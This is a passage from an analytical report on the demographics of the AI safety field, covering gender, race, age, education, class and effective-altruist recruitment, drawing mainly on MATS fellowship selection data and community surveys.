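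In MATS cohort 10, women's pass rate was 1.3 percentage points below men's, with a 95% interval for the difference from 4.3 points below to 1.7 points above. In relative terms, the interval runs from a little over half the men's rate to about a quarter above it. The data therefore make a very large disadvantage unlikely but are compatible with a moderate one. At the men's rate, about 36 women would have passed instead of 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, MATS would need about 6,500 men and 6,500 women, which is 15 times the number of women who applied in cohort 10.

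Pooling the four cohorts narrows the range. Overall, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed, a difference of 0.4 points, with an interval running from 2.4 points below the men's rate to 1.6 points above it. The pooled figures are imperfect because the measure of passing changed between cohorts and some people applied more than once. Still, if selection were the main source of the gender gap, women's pass rate should be well below men's in most cohorts, and it isn't.

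Equal pass rates don't prove that reviewers treat men and women equally. If women apply only when they are very sure of themselves, female applicants may be stronger on average than male applicants, and a fair process would pass them more often. The opposite could also be true. Finding out would require an independent measure of applicants' ability, and MATS's records are a poor source for one because MATS found that application information explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

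Women's share of those who passed has also not risen along with their share of applicants. It was 30% in cohort 7 and 28% in cohort 10. About 100 people or fewer passed in each cohort, so the lack of a rise may well be chance.

### Central and partly blinded review

Until cohort 9, MATS mentor groups mostly reviewed their own applicants. For cohort 10, MATS introduced a central review, which it calls partially blinded. A language model first screened out people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, then language models scored the rest with fixed rubrics. On the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and waitlisted about 63 more people.

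Blinding cannot have covered the whole process, because mentors could still invite applicants to interviews before ranking them, according to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* A fixed rubric can also affect men and women differently even when nobody knows their gender. Applicants whose experience was in a field distant from their chosen mentors' work kept only 60% of their research score. That would hurt women more if a larger share of them were changing fields, but the gender table does not show whether they were.

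Between cohorts 9 and 10, women's pass rate went from 0.9 points above men's to 1.3 points below it. This does not show that the new review hurt women, because the swing against them was twice as large between cohorts 7 and 8, without any central review. Completed applications also rose by 70% between cohorts 9 and 10, and the demographic questions came from a different part of the application form. Cohort 9 had already used some central review, so it doesn't fully represent the old system.

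MATS expects a better comparison once cohorts 11 and 12 have gone through central review. That comparison still will not isolate the effect of blinding, because blinding, central review and scoring by language models all began at the same time. A direct test would be to have reviewers score the same applications with and without identifying details, then compare the scores by gender.

### Degrees and first interests

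Much of the gap exists before anyone applies to work on AI safety. CSET, the Georgetown centre that produces the Research Almanac, used American government data to compare how many men and women graduate in AI-related subjects, a broad group that includes computer science, data science, bioinformatics and industrial engineering. In 2021, men earned four times as many bachelor's degrees in these subjects as women, twice as many master's degrees and more than three times as many doctorates. A decade earlier, the ratios were about five, three and four to one.

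Of the applicants to MATS's cohort 9, 35% were at bachelor's level, 36% at master's level and 28% at doctoral level. If each group had the same gender ratio as Americans who graduated at that level in AI-related subjects in 2021, women would have made up roughly 26% of applicants. Women made up 29% of those who gave a gender, so the applicant pool was about as male as the supply of graduates, or slightly less so.

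This comparison is crude because MATS takes applicants from many countries, the degree data are five years old, and some applicants want to work on policy, which doesn't require an AI-related degree. But the supply of graduates seems to explain a ratio of about three men to every woman. It cannot explain the ratio of nine to one in AE Studio's survey, or even the 4.6 to one among MATS applicants in winter 2023–24. Either something else was keeping women away at the time, or the survey and the early MATS rounds reached an unusually male part of the field.

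Men and women interested in AI safety also tend to prefer different parts of the field. MATS compared the research interests of 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes who had given their gender. Men were most over-represented among those interested in interpretability, and women among those interested in AI governance. Women were also over-represented among those interested in cooperative AI. MATS suggested that the fields people came from explained the difference, estimating that men make up about 80% of software engineers and physicists and women about 60% of people in the humanities.

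If so, the number of places in each subject affects the gender ratio even when every mentor chooses fairly. In winter 2024–25, by MATS's provisional count, 18 of its 77 fellows were to work on interpretability and eight on governance. A fellowship with more governance places would probably admit more women. Safety non-profits and government bodies employ many policy staff, so data from technical fellowships may overstate the share of men in the field. However, nobody has measured the gender ratio among policy researchers separately.

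How people first hear of the field may also affect the gap. ARENA advertises mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board, through AI safety channels and to its own mailing list, because it wants people who already know something about the subject. A woman with a suitable degree who follows none of these is unlikely to see the advert. There are no figures on how many such women there are, or on how many women see the adverts and decide not to apply.

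### Mentors and networks

The ratio of 12 men to one woman among mentors in winter 2023–24 suggests that women are much scarcer at senior levels, but 13 people are too few to be strong evidence. If one in five potential mentors had been a woman, a group of that size would still have included at most one woman nearly a quarter of the time. The ratio was also higher among AE Studio's more experienced respondents, but that survey was small too.

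If the difference is real, it could arise because women leave more often or are promoted less often than men, or because today's senior researchers entered when the field was more male. In the latter case, the gap should narrow as recent entrants gain experience. Researchers could separate the two explanations by following the same people for several years and comparing how many men and women stay, but nobody appears to have done so.

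Professional networks could keep the senior group mostly male for longer. MATS describes its selection as a "chain of trust". For winter 2024–25, its staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and got 12. The advisers rated 87 prospective mentors. MATS accepted those with an average of seven out of ten or more, plus some rated between five and seven to broaden the range of research. The mentors then chose the fellows. In cohort 10, references from people at AI safety organisations were more strongly linked to selection than any other kind of reference (MATS, 2026). If senior researchers mostly know other men, women will find it harder to get such references or high ratings as mentors.

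MATS had advisers declare conflicts of interest and deliberately added mentors in neglected research areas. It aimed for diversity in research topics, though, and published the mentors' research tracks but not their gender.

The pass rates are some evidence against the network explanation, at least for fellows, because mentors make the final choice of fellows and women's overall pass rate is close to men's. Networks could still affect who applies, who later gets a job and who becomes a mentor, but no comparable data exist for these stages. Hiring is a likely place for such an effect, given the weight employers put on references.

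### Culture, harassment and retention

Evidence on how women experience the field consists almost entirely of personal accounts. Claire Short founded Athena, a research programme for women in alignment, mainly on the basis of interviews with women in alignment and effective altruism. She concluded that the field needed to keep qualified women who might otherwise leave. She also cited academic studies, but critics on the Effective Altruism Forum found them methodologically weak, and she later regretted emphasising them. Her interviews are better evidence on this question because they concern the field itself. But women still in the field cannot explain why others left, and interviews do not measure how common a problem is.

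The most specific account comes from a woman who had worked full time in AI safety for five years when she joined the discussion about Athena. She was often the only woman at lab meetings and workshops, and very often the only woman there who was not married to one of the men. This did not bother her, but she thought it would reasonably put others off. She considered the community much less openly hostile to women than neighbouring ones. For a while, however, it seemed to her that every senior researcher she approached for mentorship tried to date her instead and avoided her after she declined. She said that most of these advances were respectful, but that together they had serious consequences for her career.

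Her experience suggests how a skewed ratio could sustain itself. If each man asks out one female colleague a year, a woman in a balanced group is asked out once a year on average, while a woman in a group with nine men for every woman is asked out nine times. The second woman's working life is very different even if no individual man behaves badly. In a small field, she also quickly runs out of senior people who will still supervise her.

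In 2023 Time magazine reported accounts of sexual harassment and abuse from women in effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with AI safety but is much larger. Individual accounts cannot establish how common harassment is among AI safety researchers, and there is apparently no survey of it. The lack of data does not mean harassment is rare, since people who depend on a few mentors for references have good reasons to keep quiet.

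The same researcher had noticed many more women among people who joined in the previous two years than among those who joined five or more years earlier. Her impression fits the trend among MATS applicants. The difference could mean that the field has become easier for women to enter, or that many of the women who joined earlier have left.

Data on retention would help to choose between these explanations. According to MATS, 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety or security, but that figure combines men and women. MATS knows the gender of many of its applicants since 2024 and surveys its alumni, so it could probably calculate separate rates for men and women, at least for recent cohorts. But the alumni survey is voluntary, and MATS warns that the most engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to respond, so women who gave up on the field would be among the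 hardest to count.

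## What is known about researchers' race, age, education and class?

MATS has published figures on its applicants' education, and its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, has given the ages of its fellows. These sources contain almost nothing on race or class.

### Race and ethnicity

Neither AE Studio nor MATS gives a racial breakdown of the field in its written findings. If a reliable one exists elsewhere, it is not widely cited.

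MATS asked applicants to cohorts 7 to 10 about their race and compared how often members of the six largest groups passed its selection process, leaving out groups with fewer than ten people. It concluded only that the results are hard to interpret, because most groups were small and many cohort 9 applicants had no race on record.

Pass rates for small groups are hard to estimate when a fellowship passes only about 8% of its applicants. If 50 people from one group applied and four passed, the 95% interval for that group's pass rate would run from 3% to 19%. With ten applicants and one pass, it would run from 2% to 40%. Data from a single cohort could therefore fail to show that a group's chances were half or double the average, even if every applicant had answered the demographic question.

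Surveys of the wider AI field give a rough idea of the pool that safety organisations recruit from. In *Appendix B* to a Pew Research Center report, McClain, Kennedy and Gottfried (2025) write that too few Black and Hispanic AI experts responded for Pew to report their views separately, which they attribute to the make-up of the field. If they are right, safety teams that hire from the same pool probably have few Black and Hispanic members too. But Pew also had too few respondents from non-profits to report on them, and non-profits employ a large part of the safety field.

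*Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) surveyed 1,260 AI and machine-learning professionals from different demographic groups about their experience at work, including whether they felt they belonged, and 796 (63%) gave complete answers. A similar survey would be hard to do in AI safety. If the same share of McAleese's 604 technical FTEs responded, there would be about 380 answers, and a group that made up 3% of the field would have about 11 respondents. Colleagues could probably identify them, so they would have a good reason not to answer.

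American racial categories also don't fit an international field well. A typical form offers White, Black, Asian and Hispanic. "Asian" covers both a researcher from Chennai, who may wait decades for a green card, and a Californian with Korean grandparents, who needs no visa. "Black" covers both African Americans and Nigerians, though the United States suspended visas for many Nigerians in 2025. A Spaniard counts as Hispanic under the federal definition, while forms treat Brazilians inconsistently. Until 2024 the federal standard counted people from the Middle East and North Africa as white, and many forms still do. Other countries use different categories, and French law restricts the collection of racial data.

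Even with perfect answers, whether a group is over-represented would depend on the population it is compared with. Asian people make up about 7% of the American population and about 60% of the world's. If a quarter of safety researchers were Asian, the group would be heavily over-represented relative to the United States but under-represented relative to the world. Asking where people grew up, as well as their race, would make the results easier to interpret. It might also reduce blank answers, since some foreign applicants may skip the race question because none of the options describes them.

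### Age and seniority

The median MATS fellow is 27, Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview from around January 2026. The youngest was 18, the minimum age, and the oldest in the latest round was about 55 to 60. Most of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey were also under 30. Kidd doubted that these respondents were typical of the field but said they might be. Both samples lean towards newcomers, and neither source gives the ages of paid staff. The AI Security Institute, for example, has hired former intelligence officers and weapons inspectors, who are probably older than most fellows.

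Because the field is growing quickly, many people in it are inexperienced, whatever their age. McAleese's count of technical FTEs doubled between 2022 and 2025, so about half of the people in the 2025 count must have joined within those three years, or somewhat fewer if he missed some people in 2022. Some teams have grown faster. According to Kidd, Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and FAR.AI was doubling. When a team triples in a year, at least two-thirds of its members have been there for less than a year.

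This puts pressure on the people who can supervise. Kidd had heard of managers at OpenAI with 10 to 20 direct reports and of one on Anthropic's alignment science team with 18. In MATS's winter 2023–24 round, the median fellow got two hours of a mentor's time a week. At that rate, a manager with 18 reports would spend 36 hours a week on supervision, so they either do little else or give each person much less. Rocket and colleagues found that for 95% of mentors, time spent on one more fellow would have come out of their own projects.

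MATS also interviewed 31 senior people at safety organisations about whom they wanted to hire. Most wanted researchers who could run experiments and improve on existing ideas. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted people who could manage researchers. Kidd explained that such people are hard to find because they need both management skills and research experience. In a young field, few people have had time to acquire both.

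Fellows also learn from each other. In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 82% said their peers were a significant part or the most valuable part of the programme, and 72% said the same of mentorship. That is good news for a field short of supervisors, but peers cannot provide the references from senior people that employers rely on.

With so few senior researchers, each has a lot of influence over who enters the field and what they work on. In winter 2023–24 Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, supervised 10 of the 63 MATS fellows. "Senior" here refers more to standing than age, as Nanda became well known in the field very young. The 20 to 40 advisers who now rate prospective mentors also largely determine the programme's mix of subjects. Kidd thought they might be biased in some ways, and said they had tended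 to rate governance researchers relatively low. Governance's share of the programme had barely changed in two years.

References show the influence of insiders on individual careers. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that a reference from an AI safety organisation raised an applicant's chance of being ranked by a mentor by 12.4%. Mentors ranked only 8.6% of all applicants, so the effect is substantial only if this figure means percentage points. The reference may not be the cause, because applicants who have one have usually already worked in the field, which is itself a reason to choose them.

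Alumni also value these connections. A later MATS survey drew 123 replies, mostly from its more recent rounds. Asked how the programme had helped them, 24 people named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor. Skills have the most mentions in MATS's table, with 32, though its commentary ranks them below connections and credentials.

### Education

The best data on education cover MATS applicants. The table below gives their level of education in five cohorts, from summer 2024 to summer 2026.

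| Cohort | Completed applications | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 878 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10 | 2,210 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The figures for cohorts 6 to 9 contradict MATS's conclusion that applicants are becoming less formally credentialed. Bachelor's-level applicants fell from about 520 to 450, while doctoral-level applicants rose from about 240 to 360. The bachelor's share did not rise from any cohort to the next. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* repeats part of the conclusion that credentials are declining.

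Only cohort 10 could support the idea that doctoral applicants are becoming rarer, and its figures are incomplete. MATS leaves applicants with no recorded education out of the columns but seems to keep them in the total, so about 550 people, a quarter of cohort 10, are missing from the table. The true doctoral share is between 8%, if none of them was at doctoral level, and 33%, if all of them were. It is probably closer to 33%, because the bachelor's share was the same as in cohort 9 and the master's share was only four points lower, which makes the missing share roughly the size of the drop in doctoral applicants. A change in how the form recorded doctorates would produce this pattern, though MATS does not mention one.

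Rocket and colleagues found that 3% of the winter 2023–24 fellows had no college education, 38% were at bachelor's level, 30% at master's level and 28% at doctoral level. Almost half were students, and the doctoral group probably includes people still studying for a doctorate. Kidd counted only completed degrees for the more recent fellows, and said that 20% had no bachelor's degree and about 15% had a doctorate. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because an undergraduate counts as "bachelor's level" in the first and as having no degree in the second. The alumni survey recorded the highest degree people held, and found that 40% had a bachelor's, 40% a master's and 20% a doctorate.

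Fellows are highly educated compared with the general population, but most do not have a doctorate. It is less clear how much degrees matter after admission. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested whether education, coding scores and other application data predicted mentors' later ratings of fellows. Together, these features explained 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9. (MATS's summary gives an upper limit of 25%, which is inconsistent with its own table.) No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

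That result covers only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort, all of whom had already passed a demanding selection. Fellows with little education probably had some other strength, such as an impressive project, so a degree would look less important among fellows than among applicants. Kidd said that fellows with earlier research experience did much better on average, and he thought many people should finish a bachelor's degree and a doctorate first. He also thought young people had one advantage because they were more likely to have used the latest AI tools constantly.

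These figures don't show which universities people attended. Two of the alumni whose work MATS described in 2024 were graduate students, one at Oxford and one at Imperial College London, but MATS chose those examples, so they may not be typical. The field's hubs are near Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, and employers rely on personal contacts, so graduates of such universities probably have an advantage. Testing that would require comparing where applicants and fellows studied.

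### Class background

None of the figures above covers parents' income or education, or whether researchers were the first in their family to attend university, so what follows is inference from the costs and risks of entering the field.

The most obvious cost is several months without an ordinary salary. MATS paid fellows $40 an hour in summer 2023. Alumni later told the organisers they would have accepted an average of $13.50 an hour, or $2,160 a month, and about a third would have come for nothing. Some said they had savings, other funding or a job to return to, while others mentioned the free housing and food. The organisers cut the stipend to $30 an hour for the following winter, which let them take about 18 more fellows.

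Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence comes only from alumni, so it leaves out anyone who could not afford to join. They had heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. Even among alumni, 15% found the new rate too low. A lower stipend creates more places but makes them less useful to people without savings, and the people it deters are harder to count than the extra fellows.

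Before the winter 2023–24 round, Nanda ran a five-week training phase that also served as his selection process. Funding covered stipends for 24 people, and another 15 took part unpaid. Someone with rent to pay and no savings would have found it hard to take part without a stipend.

MATS now covers most of the direct costs of taking part. For its ten-week autumn 2026 programme, it offered $5,000 a month in cash (about $11,500 in total), plus housing, meals and travel. A single person with no debts could live on that and save more than in many graduate jobs. A person who supports relatives, or would have to give up a permanent job, would still be taking a considerable risk.

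Getting a place at MATS can take a long time. The program accepted 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24, and for cohort 10 it made offers to 5.7% (126 of 2,203). Some mentors set long unpaid tasks, and Nanda's takes ten hours. Mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-time applicants, though the difference was much smaller among those who reached the final stage. Much of the difference is probably because persistent applicants are stronger or have improved since their first attempt. But improving takes time, and people whose families can support them can more easily spend another six months on independent research before reapplying.

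The period after a fellowship is also uncertain. MATS fellows receive grants from a third party and are not MATS employees, so they do not get the health insurance that often comes with an American job. About 75% go on to an extension of six months or more. In the 2024 alumni survey, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently, often on short grants. One had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

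Pay is high for those who get jobs in the field. Kidd guessed that a junior engineer on a safety team at a leading AI company might earn about $350,000 a year, but stressed that he had no private data. He estimated that most jobs at METR pay more than $300,000 and that research scientists at FAR.AI earn $100,000 to $170,000. Someone from a poor family who got one of these jobs could quickly repay the cost of entering the field, but the difficulty is paying that cost up front with no guarantee of a job.

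## How much of the field's make-up comes from effective altruist and rationalist recruitment?

Effective altruists and rationalists founded many of the organisations on McAleese's list and still run or fund most of the large fellowships. Nobody has measured what share of today's researchers came through these communities. The share is probably high at the non-profits in Berkeley and London, and low among the academics who now write most of the field's conference papers.

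### From a student group to a job

Recruitment usually starts at a university or on a forum. EA outreach has long concentrated on highly ranked universities, and many campuses now have separate AI safety groups. Kairos, a non-profit that had three employees until spring 2026, supports the students who run them. Coefficient Giving has paid stipends to student organisers.

Some people find LessWrong before they find AI safety. In the site's 2024 survey, 22% of those who said how they had discovered it named *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades. He finished the book in 2015, but 19% of people who had joined in the past year still named it. Among all respondents, 17% came through links from the blogger Scott Alexander, 13% through friends, and only 5% through effective altruism sites.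 LessWrong depends on donations from readers and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money.

The next step is often a course. BlueDot Impact grew out of a reading programme started by effective altruists in Cambridge, and Coefficient Giving has been one of its main funders. Some people then join a remote programme such as SPAR, which Kairos runs with Coefficient Giving's support, or AI Safety Camp, which relies on small grants and donations. The next stage is a fellowship such as MATS, which says it could not run its upcoming programmes without donations from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in effective altruism.

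Fellows then need a reference and a job. The same funders often pay salaries at non-profits, while AI companies and governments pay their own staff. By one estimate from inside the field, Coefficient Giving provides well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety. If so, one foundation helps pay for nearly every step before a company or government job.

Many people get safety jobs without going through effective altruist or rationalist recruitment. MATS found that the leading AI companies mostly choose engineers they already employ to build safety measures into their products. Outsiders have a better chance of getting research jobs, especially if they have rare expertise or a strong commitment to safety. A large part of the companies' safety staff may therefore have had no contact with effective altruism.

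Safety organisations fill some non-research jobs from inside the community. They hire accountants and lawyers from anywhere, but they want programme managers who already know the field, so they look for them there. For people who run fellowships or advise newcomers, the closest outside source of candidates is EA community organisers.

Fellowships matter more each year because of their size. An unpublished count suggests that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of full-time staff on McAleese's 2025 list. Most fellows cannot expect a job at the organisations on that list, so the people who select fellows, and those who later choose among them, have a great deal of influence over the field's future make-up.

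### What fellowship alumni did before and after

The hand-compiled dataset of 647 alumni and current fellows is the best available record of movement between programmes. It covers nine fellowships that could lead directly to a job. Three of them, MATS, GovAI and ERA, account for nearly two-thirds of the people in it.

| Fellowship | People | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
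|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos (European policy) | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Tarbell (journalism) | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |

People seem to go on from ERA to other programmes, while they more often reach MATS after doing something else. Governance has its own close network of programmes, in which GovAI shares thirteen people with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos.

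Only 12.4% of fellows had done a fellowship before, and this figure seems to include remote programmes such as SPAR. The dataset's compiler concluded from this that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual channels. But the dataset doesn't record who had belonged to an EA student group, taken a BlueDot course or read LessWrong for years, so someone who had done all three could still count as a newcomer.

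Current fellows have had no time to do a second programme, which lowers the dataset's "after" figures. The alumni lists are also incomplete. The dataset has 12 people from IAPS, four of whom had done another fellowship, yet it shows nine links between IAPS and GovAI alone, so at least five IAPS alumni must be missing from the IAPS list.

The compiler also estimated that about 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety and around 30 (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. These estimates are weaker because the compiler made them quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, without formally defining what counted as working in AI safety.

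A second fellowship could be wasteful, since the place might have gone to someone new. It could also be a reasonable way to change careers, if some people need six months of money and mentoring and others only three. The data are consistent with both explanations.

### Do the source communities look like the field?

If the safety field simply inherited its make-up from EA and LessWrong, its demographics should resemble theirs. The table compares figures for safety researchers and MATS with the 2024 EA and LessWrong surveys.

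| | EA survey | LessWrong survey | Alignment researchers (AE Studio) | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 2,078 | 279 | About 125 | Varies |
| Men per woman | 2.6 | 6.9 | About 9 | 2.1 (latest applicants) |
| Age | Median 31 | Median 31 | Mostly under 30 | Median 27 (fellows) |
| White | 75% | 82% | – | – |
| Doctorate | – | 9% | – | 20% (alumni) |

All of these samples are self-selected. The organisers of the EA survey say nobody knows the community's true composition, and suspect that less committed members are less likely to respond. The EA survey's sample was about 40% smaller than in 2022. The LessWrong survey's organiser promoted it less than in the previous year, when it received 558 responses.

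The gender data fit, in one respect, the idea that the field inherited its make-up from the communities it recruits from. Men outnumber women nine to one among the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample and seven to one on LessWrong, where AE Studio found most of those researchers. Men made up 84% of the AE Studio sample and 81% of the LessWrong sample, a difference well within the margin of error. The nine-to-one ratio may therefore reflect who uses LessWrong as much as who works in the field.

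AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists and found about two men for every woman. Comparing that with the nine-to-one ratio in alignment research exaggerates the difference, because AE Studio excluded people doing technical alignment work from its EA survey. The much larger EA survey, which has no such restriction, found 2.6 men for every woman. It also found that men were more likely than women to plan a career in research, while women more often chose community building, communication or work that helps organisations run. So even if EA supplied every safety researcher, the researchers would be more male than EA as a whole.

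Women make up a larger share of recent MATS applicants than of either the EA or rationalist community, so MATS must either recruit well beyond these communities or attract women from them at a higher rate than men. The share of women is higher among newer EA members than older ones, which could explain some of the difference. But graduates in AI-related subjects include about three men for every woman, almost the same ratio as in EA, so gender figures alone are not enough to tell whether MATS recruits from EA or from computer science departments.

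The field's age profile fits the recruitment explanation better. The median respondent to the EA survey first got involved at 24, so a few years later they would be close to the age of the median MATS fellow. The median age in EA rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024, while young people keep entering the safety field.

The field could have inherited part of its educational and racial make-up from the effective altruist and rationalist communities, but the data on safety researchers' education and race needed to check this are missing. Almost 30% of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, most often Oxford, Cambridge or Harvard. But safety employers near those universities might hire their graduates even if EA did not exist. Effective altruists were 83% white in 2018 and 75% white in 2024.

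The field may also get some of its politics from these movements. About 55% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with about 80% of its effective altruists. Only four alignment researchers and two effective altruists were conservatives. Alignment researchers also gave more weight to liberty and less to compassion in a moral values questionnaire. LessWrong has a strong libertarian tradition, and 28% of its respondents chose that label in 2024, compared with 7% in the EA survey. The alignment researchers probably got some of their outlook from LessWrong, though, again, the AE Studio survey recruited most of them there.

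Belonging to EA does not by itself make someone want to work on AI. The effective altruists in AE Studio's survey rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, though they expected the community to put AI risk first. AE Studio found that funding matched this expected ranking better than the actual one, and suggested that funders such as Open Philanthropy cared more about existential risk than ordinary members did. The safety field draws on the part of EA that agrees with those funders, and that part need not have the same demographics as the whole.

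Recruitment from effective altruism and rationalism explains the field's geography poorly. London's share of respondents to the EA survey has stayed fairly high, while the Bay Area's has fallen. Yet about half of technical safety staff are in the Bay Area, which suggests that jobs and access to models draw them there. Recruitment from these communities also can't explain the Chinese researchers who entered through doctorates, or the former intelligence officers and weapons inspectors at Britain's institute.

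### How selection can preserve opinions

A fellowship can select people who share its organizers' opinions as well as their backgrounds. For its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched a reference ordering. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the aim was to find people who wanted to work on AI safety "for the right reasons". Each stream, a group led by one or more mentors, listed its preferred candidates, and MATS checked how many came from each fifth of applicants by score.

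| Applicants by score | Average score | Invited to a work test | Ranked by a stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Top fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% |

Streams ranked about 64 people from the top fifth by score and 17 from the bottom fifth, but the score is a poor guide to any one applicant's chances. A randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

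MATS concluded that the score adds little by the last stage because most low scorers have already dropped out, but its own figures suggest the score loses less of its usefulness than that. Among the 791 technical applicants who reached that stage, a ranked applicant still had a higher score than an unranked one 61% of the time.

Past involvement in AI safety predicted how MATS applicants were ranked much less well than their opinions about risk did. The number of kinds of experience they listed, such as courses, research programmes and organisations, predicted ranking barely better than a coin toss (53%), and length of involvement did a little better (60%). This is some evidence against the idea that MATS is closed to people who haven't done the right programmes. But the count gives a serious research project the same weight as a short course, and a fault in the form mixed up the follow-up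 questions, so it is hard to tell from the records whether any particular course helped.

The link between scores and selection could have an innocent explanation. The skills that MATS teaches are also useful for making AI more capable, and donors who fund safety research don't want to train people who will use those skills for something else. Chris Ackerman argued in a memo that MATS should filter more strictly for commitment to safety. The score also partly measures knowledge, because people who have studied the field's arguments are more likely to produce something close to the reference ordering. The score was not part of the formula for technical applicants, and mentors may have preferred high scorers simply because they were better prepared.

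A more critical explanation starts from the fact that any ranking of AI risks is itself an opinion. An applicant who knows the literature well but ranks the risks differently gets a low score, while one who has spent time in the community can guess what the organisers want to hear. MATS did not publish the ranking with its analysis, so outsiders cannot judge how debatable it is. Successful fellows later become colleagues, referees and sometimes mentors, and choose the next applicants, so a set of opinions can persist without anyone acting in bad faith.

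MATS calls the risk-ranking question a cheap and effective screen and recommends keeping it. But the data show only that the score agrees with the choices of mentors and reviewers, not that high scorers do better research. Over three cohorts, results on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards, and MATS's overall analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. Checking the risk-ranking score the same way would require mentors' ratings of the tenth cohort's fellows.

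MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* used an AI model to sort applicants' referees, up to two each, into eight types. Having a referee at a safety organisation helped, but applicants with referees in government, policy bodies or industries outside AI tended to do worse. Many of those applicants may have been career changers with less relevant experience.

Having a referee at a safety organisation was also modestly linked to the ratings mentors later gave fellows, but most of the link disappeared when MATS controlled for other information about the fellows. Such a reference therefore seems to help applicants get in more than it predicts how they will perform. As with degrees, though, the link may look weaker among fellows than it would among all applicants.

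Foundations face the same trade-off when they hire the people who decide on grants. An estimated 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide hand out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. In 2026, one of them, who works on AI governance, explained that foundations often hire young people who share their aims because experienced safety researchers are too useful where they are, experienced outsiders don't always work out, and commitment to the cause does not depend on experience. The grantmaker had also entered the profession young. The argument is sensible for any single appointment, but a foundation that follows it every time will have few staff who question its assumptions.

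### Are most new papers coming from outside the network?

A tracker published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. An AI model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. It put 2,328 in the AI safety class, which covers misalignment and the risks of the most capable models. Papers on fairness and most work on reliability and explainability went into other classes, so the definition is much narrower than ETO's. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not counting that year's NeurIPS.

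The tracker searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, and an AI model then checked each match. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a name on the list, compared with 150 of 954, or about 16%, in 2026.

Nine papers are too few to establish a trend, but the other years also suggest that the share fell. Over the whole period, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link. Before 2026, about 450 of 1,350 did, or a third, so the share in 2026 was about half the earlier average. The number of linked papers still rose because the total grew so fast.

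The makers estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations. Their list may also lack some newer organisations, which would make recent years look less connected than they were. But the search would have to have missed about half of the links in 2026 to account for the whole fall. BlueDot, which is part of the network under study, gave a small grant for the project, which found evidence that the network's share is shrinking.

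A link to the list is a poor measure of ties to EA or the rationalists. The list includes Google DeepMind, whose staff appear on 107 of the papers, and Mila in Montreal. Leaving out such organisations would lower the network's share further. However, much of the network's own research appears in blog posts, reports and papers outside these conferences, which the tracker omits. It found only nine papers on control, Redwood Research's speciality.

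Funding acknowledgements come closer to measuring the EA link. About 5% of the papers (120) acknowledge Open Philanthropy, and ten acknowledge the next most common philanthropic funder, the EA-linked Long-Term Future Fund. Most conference papers on safety could evidently be written without this money. But funding does not show how an author became interested in the subject. A doctoral student who took a BlueDot course and then worked on a government grant would count as an outsider, and an engineer at Google DeepMind who has never heard of effective altruism would count as part of the network.

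## How does the field differ from AI ethics and mainstream machine learning?

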